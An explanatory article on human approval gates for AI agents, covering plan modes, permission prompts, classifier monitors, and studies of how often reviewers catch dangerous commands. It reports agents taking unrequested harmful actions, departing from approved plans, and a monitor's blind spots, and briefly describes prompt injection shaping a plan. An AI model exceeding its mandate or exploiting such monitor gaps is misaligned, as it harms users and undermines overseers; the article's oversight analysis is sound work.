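# Human approval between the stages of an AI agent's work: plans, risk assessments and the decision to proceed

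## How an agent's work divides into stages, and where a person can approve it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. Some steps, such as reading a file, are harmless, but others, such as deleting customer records or sending an email, are hard or impossible to undo. People who give agents this kind of work can set approval gates, which are points between two parts of the work where the agent must stop until a person, the reviewer, has made a decision. The approval request is everything the reviewer can see at the gate. A full request contains the agent's plan, the decision to be made, and a risk assessment, which is a statement of what could go wrong, how likely and serious it is, whether anyone could undo it, and what evidence supports this.

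Inside an agent, a language model chooses the next action, known as a tool call, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result to the model. Anthropic's *Agent loop*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a small job in which a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It opens the program file and the test file, edits the program, and runs the tests again, and this time all three pass. After these five tool calls, it writes a one-line report and stops. A bigger job, such as restructuring a login module and updating its tests, can take dozens of calls, and the model picks each one based on the last result.

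This loop has no built-in pauses. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* names three phases (gathering context, taking action and verifying results) and adds that they blend together. For the purpose of approval, a stage is a part of the work that people mark off and that ends in a result a person can judge. Many tasks can be divided into five stages. During investigation, the agent reads and measures. During planning, it writes down what it intends to do. During a trial, it tests the plan where mistakes do little harm, either on a copy or as a dry run, which shows what an action would change without changing it. During execution, it makes the real change. Release puts that change in front of the people who depend on it, as when a company deploys new code to its customers. The boundaries vary by field. For programming, Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends four phases: explore, plan, implement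 and commit. Committing here means recording the finished change in the project's history and proposing it to colleagues.

In an invented case that will serve as the running example, a company asks an agent to delete inactive accounts from its customer database, defining inactive as no login for 24 months. The agent investigates the database and finds 40,000 such accounts. It writes a plan for deleting them, tries the deletion on a copy of the database, and then deletes the accounts in production, the live system that customers use. Execution and release coincide here because the deletion takes effect as soon as it runs. The plan overlooks the prepaid credit held in 600 of the accounts, which is recorded in another table that the agent did not examine. Nobody has noticed this flaw, and deleting those accounts would wipe out customers' money. The trial on the copy could finish without errors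 and still not reveal the problem.

### Four places to ask for a decision

The narrowest place for approval is before a single tool call, where the request to approve it is called a permission prompt. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar approval policy in the company's coding agent, Codex. The reviewer sees the exact command and can refuse it, but sees little of what led to it or what will follow. In the deletion case, the reviewer might see a run of harmless queries and then one deletion command, with no account of how the agent arrived at its list. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, people caught only 143 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands at such prompts. Current versions of Claude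 Code now start interactive sessions in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the actions in place of a person, unless the user or the organisation chooses Manual mode.

When the plan is complete, a reviewer can see all the intended steps in order and change any part of the plan by editing a few lines of text. The reviewer cannot yet see the outcome. A plan to delete 40,000 accounts, for example, includes a prediction of what the deletion will do, and the accuracy of that prediction depends on the quality of the investigation behind it.

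A third possibility is to name certain high-risk actions in advance and require approval whenever the agent proposes one. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, give as examples a financial transaction, a write to a production database and an important email. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, a tool call labelled "destructive" always needs approval. The reviewer sees the specific action and, if the agent has run a trial, its results. The reviewer can still prevent the action, but the steps before it have already happened. In the deletion case, approval would come after the trial on the copy and before the deletion in production.

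A reviewer at the end of the work can see what the agent actually did, which no plan can show, but can correct only what can still be undone. Changes to program code can often be undone nearly completely. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, and a team can inspect the finished change before releasing it. But Anthropic warns that snapshots cannot cover actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems. Once the 40,000 accounts have been deleted from production, the reviewer is too late to prevent it, and any repair depends on whether the company kept a backup.

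### Why the end of a reasoning stage is a natural place to stop

Investigation and planning are reasoning stages, which produce text and change little else. The agent's full proposal first exists in writing when planning ends, so a person can then judge the whole proposal before the agent has carried out any of it.

*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), a study of how developers review coding agents' plans, distinguishes between the request, the plan and the finished code. The request states the change somebody wants, the plan proposes how the agent intends to make it, and the code records what the agent did. If there is no plan to read, a misunderstanding of the request shows up only in the finished code. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* makes the same point about human engineers, who often keep their approach to a change in their heads, so their colleagues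 see nothing until the change is finished and rework is slow.

Some agents have this boundary built into their design. In the plan-then-execute pattern that Del Rosario and colleagues describe, a planner writes a complete list of steps and an executor carries them out. A verifier, either a person or a second program, can inspect the plan before the executor starts. The pattern also gives some protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. If the planner finishes before the agent reads any outside material, a hidden instruction cannot add a step, though it can still corrupt the data that passes between steps.

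That protection is weaker in most of the products below because their agents investigate before they plan. Anything an agent reads while investigating, including hostile text, may shape its plan, so reviewers have reason to look for steps that nobody asked for.

Approving a plan also does not ensure that the agent will follow it. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis by Liu and colleagues of 16,991 runs of programming agents, in which the agents frequently departed from the plans they had received.

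### What happens in a plan mode

A plan mode is a setting in which an agent may read and investigate but must have its plan accepted before it changes anything. In Claude Code, going by Anthropic's current documentation, it works like this:

1. The user turns plan mode on, by pressing Shift+Tab until the status bar shows it or by typing "/plan" in front of a request. An organisation can also make it the starting mode for a project's terminal sessions.
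2. The agent reads files, runs commands to explore, and writes a plan. In most sessions Claude Code blocks edits to the source files during this time.
3. Claude Code displays the plan with three possible answers. The user can approve it and let the agent carry on in auto mode, approve it and check every edit by hand, or keep the agent planning and tell it what to change. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it directly.
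4. On approval the session leaves plan mode, and the agent starts editing under whichever form of supervision the user picked.

Each of the two approving answers accepts the plan and also sets how closely anyone will watch the agent carry it out. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* describes the usual sequence as refining the plan and then letting the agent make its edits without further prompts. For someone who works that way, accepting the plan may well be the last decision before there is a result to look at. Shift+Tab normally switches modes, but while the approval question is on the screen it approves the plan, so a user who wants to leave without approving has to press Esc first.

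How strictly plan mode keeps an agent from changing things depends on the session. File edits are simpler to control than shell commands, the instructions an agent types at a command line, because the same command line that lists files can also alter a database. Where auto mode is available, the second AI model by default checks most shell commands during planning and blocks those it rejects. Otherwise, Claude Code asks the user about any command outside a built-in list of read-only ones. If the user started a terminal session with the option to bypass permissions, neither check applies and Claude Code does not block edits either, so little except the instruction to plan and not act keeps the model from making changes. An agent would probably reach the customer database through a shell command, so anyone relying on plan mode for the account deletion should find out which of these cases applies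 before the investigation begins.

Other coding agents work in similar stages. OpenAI's *Best practices* explains that Codex gathers context, asks clarifying questions and builds a plan before implementation. The agent in Cursor's *Plan Mode* asks questions first, then researches the code and writes a plan, which the user can edit before clicking to build.

### Tools that ask for approval of several documents

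In a plan mode, a person normally reviews one document and makes one decision. Specification tools split the reasoning into several documents that people review and decide on in turn, so they can agree on what they want before they discuss how to get it.

Amazon's coding tool Kiro produces three documents before implementation starts, and the user reviews each one. Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow* starts with the requirements, which the agent writes mostly as sentences of the form "when some event occurs, the system shall respond in some way". The user checks for missing situations and adds them. The agent writes a design only after the user confirms the requirements. The design covers the technical structure, error handling and the approach to testing, and the user checks that it is feasible. The third document is a list of tasks. The user reviews the breakdown, marks which tasks are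 optional, and starts the implementation. A user who changes the requirements after the design exists can have Kiro update the later documents to match.

Kiro can also start with the design and derive the requirements from it, which Kiro's *Feature Specs* recommends for projects with strict technical limits. For reviews, Kiro's *Specs* describes a button that lets the user attach comments to exact passages and send them to the agent together. The user can skip the approval gates between documents by choosing Quick Spec, a variant in which Kiro asks its questions at the start and then generates all three documents. Kiro offers it for well-understood features where the user trusts the output.

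GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (September 2025) introduced Spec Kit, a free toolkit that works with coding agents from several companies, as a process with explicit checkpoints. The built-in workflow in GitHub's *Workflows* has four steps: specification, plan, task list and implementation. Gates after the specification and the plan let a reviewer approve or reject the work, and a rejection ends the run. There is no gate after the task list, so a reviewer who approves the plan in effect approves everything up to the finished code, including a task list that hasn't been written yet.

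Users can add or remove gates, and one of GitHub's own examples replaces the plan review with a step that needs no person. GitHub advises putting a gate before any sensitive or destructive shell command. It also warns that a gate displays only its own message or a file chosen by the workflow's author, never the next command. A reviewer could therefore approve a deletion without seeing the command, unless the author included it in the message or file.

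Spec Kit also works without the automated workflow. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* describes how the user then starts each step by typing a command. The agent waits between steps whether or not anybody reads the documents. Before implementation starts, however, the tool looks for signs of a review in the project's quality checklists, and it asks whether to proceed if any item is unticked.

These tools are for building software, but the same split between documents would also suit the deletion case. The first document might contain the sentence "When an account has had no login for 24 months, the system shall delete it." Someone from the finance department who can't read a database query can still read that sentence and ask whether it covers accounts with money in them.

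## Approving single actions compared with approving plans

In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people stopped about one dangerous command in seven. This is a good reason to ask people about fewer commands, but a weaker reason to ask them about plans instead, because the published figures for plans measure how often people refuse them, not how many bad plans they approve.

### How often people say no

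Anthropic published the test in August 2026, together with records of ordinary use. In those records, people approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. By that measure, people were about thirteen times as likely to reject a plan as a single command.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex. It also acknowledges that most of the commands were probably safe, and a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of those. The figure excludes people who had stopped answering prompts. According to the same records, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

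The 39% is easy to mistake for a catch rate, which is the share of seriously flawed requests that a reviewer stops. The two are related as follows, where p is the share of plans with a serious flaw:

rejection rate = p × catch rate + (1 − p) × share of sound plans rejected

If one plan in ten has a serious flaw, users could reach a 39% rejection rate by rejecting every flawed plan and about 32% of the sound ones, or by rejecting no flawed plans and about 43% of the sound ones. Anthropic gives neither the number of plans nor the reasons for the rejections, so readers can't tell from the figure which is more likely. A user may reject a plan because it would destroy data, is badly thought out, or uses a library they don't prefer.

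The rejection rate also depends on what Anthropic counted as a rejection. If every request to keep planning counted, a user who asked for two small revisions and then accepted the third version would have rejected two plans out of three. The rate also depends on when people choose to ask for a plan. The developers Felder and colleagues interviewed often sent small changes straight to the agent and reserved planning for large or unfamiliar work, which is likely to draw more objections. Still, users who send back two plans in five are evidently reading some of them.

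### The test with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

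The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands. Auto mode's reviewing model, a classifier, blocked 89% of the same commands (937), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six commands that the classifier let through, so adding human review after the classifier would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person has to approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless. But each tester met only one planted command, so these figures compare different testers, and Anthropic does not report whether it chose the timing at random. Fatigue also can't explain all the misses, because testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even early on. A team that only cuts the number of prompts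 therefore probably won't get its reviewers to catch most of what they now miss.

There are several reasons to be careful with the 13.6% figure. Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier. The testers were working with a stranger's practice files, so they lost nothing by approving a destructive command. People guarding their own company's data might look harder. The published results also omit how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer can catch every harmful command by refusing everything. Finally, the test covered only commands, not plans.

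The classifier's 89% also depends on the kind of danger. In a trial reported in Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having already agreed. Anthropic also wrote in the post that auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

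The account deletion would be a hard case of this kind. The user asked the agent to delete inactive accounts, so the command matches the request. A classifier or a person who looks only at the command has little reason to think of prepaid credit in another table.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session for harm. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at production level or above that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic's example of a production-level harm is deleting rows from a production database. However, users chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may well have preferred manual approval, so although the gap is consistent with the experiment, it adds little to the evidence.

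### Experiments in which people did better

Two smaller experiments, neither from a company that sells a classifier, found much higher catch rates for single actions.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited Americans who did not work in software to supervise an assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. One group decided on every action.

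Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Some steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent has built the file from raw invoice rows. A quarter of the volunteers saw a plain prompt. Another quarter saw the original restriction, the history of the file, and a sentence stating the action's effect.

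| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests among those shown | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more prompts | 13.6% |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, organised history | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

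The tasks and the people differ too much for a strict comparison, and an unrequested insurance policy is less serious than a destructive command. The rarity of the bad requests probably accounts for a good part of the gap, though none of the three experiments varied how common they were. Someone who finds a problem with every second or third request soon starts looking for one. Real work with an agent is much closer to Anthropic's set-up, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger once violations are rare.

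Hossain and colleagues varied how much the reviewer could see, which bears directly on plans. With the plain prompt, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered that to 43%, and adding the original restriction and a log of earlier steps lowered it to 33%. Arranging the same facts around their consequence lowered it to 24%, though with groups of 20 people that last improvement could be chance. But the median decision took 33 seconds with the organised history, compared with 16 with the plain prompt, and approval of harmless requests fell from 92% to 86%.

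A plan supplies some of the same context, because it shows each action's purpose and the steps around it. The experiment's result is probably the best experimental support for asking for approval of a whole stage, but the support is indirect, because the volunteers were still judging single actions and a team could use the result to build better permission prompts instead. The improvement also disappeared when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, volunteers with the organised history approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests, the same number as those with the log. A plan can easily contain such a chain. The deletion plan, for example, depends on a list of accounts, the list depends on a definition of "inactive", and the definition ignores a table that nobody opened.

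The results from Yan's other two groups give some reason for caution about asking fewer questions or asking them earlier. In one group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions itself and passed the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the person. These people blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, no better than the people who answered all 18 prompts.

The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that had set no rules. Recruitment for the third group continued after random assignment had ended, so the difference may partly reflect who was recruited. Yan did not test plans either, but it is possible that someone who has already set a rule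 or approved a plan judges later actions less strictly.

### What a permission prompt leaves out

One problem with permission prompts is that a user can read a command and still not know what it will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of how agents handle files, user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had switched the prompts off, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the files. One of its examples is a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

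A prompt also limits what the reviewer can say in reply. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting an action and rejecting the approach behind it. If a reviewer refuses only a deletion command, the agent may look for another way to delete the same accounts. By rejecting the plan, the reviewer can say that no accounts should be deleted until finance has seen the list. Salerno and colleagues also warn toolmakers against treating repeated approval as a settled preference, since it may reflect fatigue.

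### Careful readers of code who wave actions through

A survey suggests that even developers who review code carefully often click through approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how closely they review the code that agents write and the actions that agents ask to take. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers it was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

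Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures can injure people, also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. The survey can't explain these differences, but training that only recounts alarming incidents doesn't look like a promising remedy.

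Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what a change adds and removes) less often approved destructive commands or changes to production settings without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A written plan might do the same, but the survey did not ask how people review plans.

The survey did ask why developers step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Another 54% named a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% named changes beyond the request. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. A reader could notice most of the common faults in a plan, before the agent had changed anything, but could hardly notice them in a single command. This supports approval gates after planning, and Wu and colleagues likewise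 advise toolmakers to have agents confirm the goal and scope before they start. However, it applies only to misdirected work, and a plan can follow the request faithfully and still wipe out customers' credit.

These answers are all self-reported, so people may have misremembered their habits or described them too favorably. Approving "without close review" can also be sensible when the action is familiar and harmless. The survey had no question about lists of pre-approved commands, which change how many prompts a developer sees.

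### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Records of actual behaviour avoid the problem of self-report. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how Claude Code users change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn here is one stretch of the agent's work, from when it starts until it stops or somebody stops it.)

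Anthropic interprets this as experienced users moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. It acknowledges that other explanations also fit. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may only be people adjusting a setting they never liked. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. The most common reason for an interruption, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The second most common, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

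A person also has to interrupt in time, and a deletion in a production database may finish before anyone has read the line reporting it. The records support no longer having people approve every step, and Anthropic advises against rules that would require such approval. But the records don't show that watching an agent can replace a person's decision before an irreversible action.

### The plans that Atlassian's engineers approved

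In 2024, Atlassian, which makes the task tracker Jira, gave its engineers a coding agent called HULA that wrote code only after an engineer had approved its plan. The engineer picked a task, HULA proposed which files to change and how, and the engineer could edit the proposal before approving it. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) reports that HULA produced plans for 527 tasks and that engineers approved 433 of them, or 82%. The other 18% includes cases where the engineer went no further, as well as any rejections.

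Most of the approved plans did not lead to code in the product. HULA wrote code for 376 of the tasks, engineers proposed that code to their colleagues for 95, and 56 of those proposals were accepted into the product. The coding step may explain this drop, but there is also evidence of problems with the plans. In a survey of 109 users, only 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the task description. When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues ran HULA without human help on 369 finished Atlassian tasks, it found on average 30% of the files that needed changing. These results make the 82% approval rate weak evidence that the plans were good. They do not prove that engineers approved bad plans, because the 369 tasks were different ones and engineers could correct the list of files in live use.

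Approving the plan also carried little risk, because the engineer would get only a draft of some code and could throw it away. Many sensible people would approve a doubtful plan on those terms. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten developers, some of whom accepted plans they did not fully understand for much the same reason. Six of the ten skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed quickly through the review. Deleting 40,000 accounts can't be undone so easily, and it would be a mistake to review that plan with habits learned on disposable code.

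HULA ran on GPT-4, and current agents probably write far better plans. Better plans are useful overall, but they make the reviewer's job harder, because flaws are rarer and more of the plans deserve approval.

### No test of a dangerous step in a plan

A brief search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no experiment in which researchers planted a dangerous step in a plan and counted how many reviewers stopped it, though one may exist outside that search. Without such an experiment, nobody can say whether the catch rate for plans is closer to 14% or 76%, or whether it falls over a day of reading plans, as it seems to over a session of answering prompts.

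A team that adds a human approval step after planning therefore has no measurements that justify removing the checks on the commands that follow. It can give most routine approval prompts to a classifier instead of people, who handle them badly. For the few actions that no one can undo, it is still worth having a person decide separately, with more information than the command alone.

The missing experiment would present the same hazard as a plan and as a single action. Half of the reviewers would see the plan for deleting the inactive accounts and half would see the deletion command, each mixed in with many harmless requests. The researchers would count both the hazards each group caught and the harmless requests it refused. They would need to plant two kinds of flaw. An attentive reviewer can find a step that deletes the backups by reading the request, but can catch the missing check for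 prepaid credit only by knowing, or thinking to ask, what else an account might hold.

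## Choosing where the workflow should stop

Teams have to place their approval gates without knowing how many flawed plans their reviewers will catch. They can still choose sensibly, because the best places depend mainly on what each stage makes hard to undo and how much work a late discovery would waste. The choice takes four steps:

1. List the stages of the task and the result that each one produces.
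2. For each stage, write down what nobody could undo afterwards and what would be slow or expensive to redo.
3. Estimate how likely the agent is to make a serious mistake in each stage.
4. Place a gate before any action that could do lasting harm, unless the gate would cost more than the harm it is likely to prevent. Then add a gate wherever an early check would save more work than it takes.

A list of irreversible actions can easily be too short. Deleting data is an obvious entry. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives less obvious ones in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), such as emailing someone outside the organisation or making a change that creates an obligation, like a sale. Irreversible actions can also harm people who have no part in the task. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes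 an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it.

The best evidence of how likely an agent is to make a mistake is its record on similar tasks. Where there is no record, IMDA's list of risk factors can help. Mistakes are more likely when the task is complicated, when the agent is free to choose its own steps, and when it reads from outside systems that could contain hostile text.

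A gate can prevent harm or save rework. As agents improve and waste less work, a gate that only saves rework soon takes more time than it saves. A gate before an irreversible action can still be worthwhile when the agent is usually right, because a single mistake may do serious damage.

### When a gate against harm pays for itself

A gate against harm is worth having when

p × d × L > C

An approval gate is worthwhile only if p × d × L > C, where p is the chance that the request contains a serious error, d is the reviewer's catch rate, L is the loss that stopping the error would prevent, and C is the cost of the review and the delay, including any wait for a busy reviewer. The left side is the average loss that the gate prevents. The catch rate must therefore be above C / (p × L).

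In the account deletion example, suppose that the 600 accounts with prepaid credit hold $200 each, so deleting them would cost $120,000. Suppose also that one such plan in 20 contains an error of this size and that a review costs $30 (these numbers, like the others in the example, are invented). Without a gate, the average loss per plan is 5% of $120,000, or $6,000, so the gate saves money if the reviewer catches more than 0.5% of the errors. If the company could restore the accounts from a backup for $2,000, the average loss would be only $100, and the reviewer would have to catch more than 30%.

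| Chance of a serious error | Loss prevented | Catch rate needed for a $30 review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $120,000 | 0.5% |
| 1% | $120,000 | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | $120,000 | 25% |
| 5% | $2,000 | 30% |
| 1% | $2,000 | No reviewer could make it pay |

The paid testers who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands would be good enough for the first two rows and not for the others.

A company should be slow to rely on the lower rows. The $2,000 figure holds only if the backup works. If the backup has a one-in-ten chance of failing, the average loss from an error rises to $13,800, and the catch rate needed falls from 30% to about 4%. Very low error rates are also hard to establish. A team that has watched 100 deletions go well can't rule out an error rate of 3%, because at that rate 100 deletions in a row would still go well about one time in 20.

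The test leaves out the cost of wrongly refusing sound plans. If reviewers refuse 30% of sound plans and each refusal wastes $100 of work, the average cost of a review rises from $30 to $58.50. Reviewing the deletion without a backup would then require a catch rate of about 1%, which doesn't change the decision, but reviewing the deletion with a working backup would require 58.5%.

A reviewer who doesn't know about the prepaid credit may never catch that flaw, and so may not achieve even a 0.5% catch rate. Passing the test therefore means only that a gate is worth having if the reviewer has a real chance of noticing the error.

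*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, calculates what share of cases must go to a person for the whole system to reach a target reliability. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised that share by 23 percentage points on average. Even 80% is optimistic compared with the experiments on single actions, where the best group caught 76% of bad requests.

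Errors can also spread from one action to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this in a formula for the average cost of an action:

cost = (1 − a) × c + a × h × (1 + βa)

If errors don't spread from one unreviewed action to others, the lowest-cost policy is to review every action when the expected harm from leaving one unreviewed is greater than the cost of reviewing it, and to review none otherwise. If errors do spread, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when the expected harm from each is less than the cost of review. In one worked example, the harm per action is a third of the cost of review, and the lowest-cost policy is to review about a fifth of the actions.

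This is an argument for some gates in long tasks where each action looks too minor to justify one. But the formula assumes that review prevents all harm from the actions reviewed. It also gives only the share of actions to review, so a team still has to decide which ones.

### How an early check saves rework

If every mistake can be repaired, the question is how to finish the task correctly in the least time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model to answer it. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. People who found a wrong result usually went through the same cycle:

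1. They confirmed whether the result was what they wanted.
2. If it wasn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error.
3. They corrected the error by telling the agent what to do differently.
4. They waited while the agent redid that step and everything after it.

In the model, each part of the cycle takes a certain time, and each step has a certain chance of success. One wrong step makes everything after it wrong too. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step i and will next check it after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is T[i, j], which is the sum of three parts:

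- the time to confirm the result after step j
- P(steps i+1 to j are all right) × the best time from j
- for each step m from i+1 to j, P(the first error is in step m) × (time to diagnose steps i+1 to m + time to correct step m + time to redo steps m to j + the best time from m−1)

The "best time from j" is the smallest T[j, k] over all possible places k for the next check. It is zero once the user has verified the last step. After an error in step m, the calculation returns to step m−1 because the agent might get step m wrong again.

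The algorithm works backwards because the shortest expected time to finish from an early step depends on the shortest times from later steps. There is always a check after the last step. The algorithm first finds the expected time when only that step remains. It then moves back one step at a time, comparing every possible place for the next check and recording the quickest. When it reaches the beginning, it has the best next check for every starting point. A user who finds an error and returns to an earlier step can use the same results, unless the agent changes its plan.

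Zhou and colleagues leave the correction time out of this calculation. The user has to correct every error sooner or later, so the correction time does not affect where the checks should go.

A task with two steps is small enough to work by hand. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of success, and that confirming a result, diagnosing a step and redoing a step take one minute each. Let B be the expected time when only step 2 remains:

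B = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + B), so B = 1.75

The user spends one minute confirming the step. One time in five it is wrong, which costs a minute of diagnosis and a minute of redoing and then leaves the user where they started. If the user checks after each step, the expected time for the whole task is A:

A = 1 + 0.8 × 1.75 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + A), so A = 3.5

If the user checks only at the end, it is E:

E = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2 + E) + 0.16 × (2 + 1 + 1.75), so E = 2.95

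In the last equation, 0.2 is the chance that step 1 is wrong, in which case the agent has to redo both steps. The chance that step 1 is right and step 2 is wrong is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. These times exclude the agent's first attempt, which takes equally long either way.

Checking only at the end is quicker here because redoing the work is so cheap. If redoing a step takes five minutes, the same equations give 5.95 minutes for a single check at the end and 5.5 for a check after each step. The two policies break even when redoing a step takes 3.2 minutes. A more reliable agent reverses the result again:

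| Chance that a step succeeds | Minutes to redo a step | Check only at the end | Check after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 2.95 | 3.50 |
| 80% | 5 | 5.95 | 5.50 |
| 95% | 5 | 2.05 | 2.74 |

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a task with 16 steps. When each step had a success rate of 70% or less, the model placed a check after nearly every one. At 99%, it placed only one, at the end. When they made four middle steps less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered around those four.

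A team can keep its estimate of the success rate current by starting from a published benchmark and adding each new success or failure, as Zhou and colleagues suggest. For example, a team might begin as if it had seen nine successes and one failure, which gives an estimate of 90%. After 30 more successes and no more failures, the estimate is 39 out of 40, or 97.5%, and some of the checks are probably no longer worth the time.

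### What the extra checks achieved in an experiment

Zhou and colleagues asked 48 people to supervise simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each person did each task twice, once with checks at the points given by the model and once with a single check at the end. The checks along the way reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 (81%) preferred them.

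The saving depended heavily on when the agent made its error. It was about 29% for early errors and about 2% for errors in the middle. For late errors, the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that early errors often come from a badly communicated goal, and they recommend that agents show a plan before starting. The result gives some indirect support for a gate after planning, but the people in the experiment checked an agent's actions, not its plans.

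The average saving would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because every pair of runs in the comparison contained an error. At the error rates that Zhou and colleagues assumed for their agents, about a third of runs would have had no errors, and in those runs the extra checks could only have added time. Current agents also make fewer mistakes than the agents those rates were based on.

Real agents are less predictable than the simulated ones, whose error rates and working times were fixed for each task. The agent was working for about 78% of the measured time. Someone who does other work while the agent runs would gain less from a shorter run and might lose more from each interruption.

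The model also has a reviewer who recognises every wrong result at a check, but the eight people in the earlier study missed an error in five of their 40 trials.

Most importantly for dangerous tasks, the model counts only time. A wrong date in a booking and a deleted file count equally if they take equally long to fix, and the model cannot represent a mistake that nobody can fix. Zhou and colleagues propose future versions that include money and risk, with compulsory checks before high-stakes actions no matter how accurate the agent seems. Until then, the model is useful for long, repetitive work with repairable mistakes, but it should not be used to decide whether deleting customer accounts needs a person's approval.

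### Where developers and official guidance put the gates

Developers want checks both to prevent harm and to save rework. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, where the main concern is harm, and 57% wanted it to check in when its instructions were ambiguous. Checking ambiguous instructions mostly saves rework, although it can also prevent harm if the instruction is to delete something.

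Ready-made instructions for agents often include human approval before the most dangerous actions. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) analysed 50 reusable "loops" from a public catalogue. A loop gives an agent a goal, a way to verify the result and a rule for stopping, so that it can work without being prompted at each step. Human approval appeared in 36% of the loops, mainly before actions that were destructive, financial, external or in production. Many of the other loops may do nothing irreversible, and so may not need approval. Macedo coded a single catalogue by hand, so the figure may not hold for agents in general.

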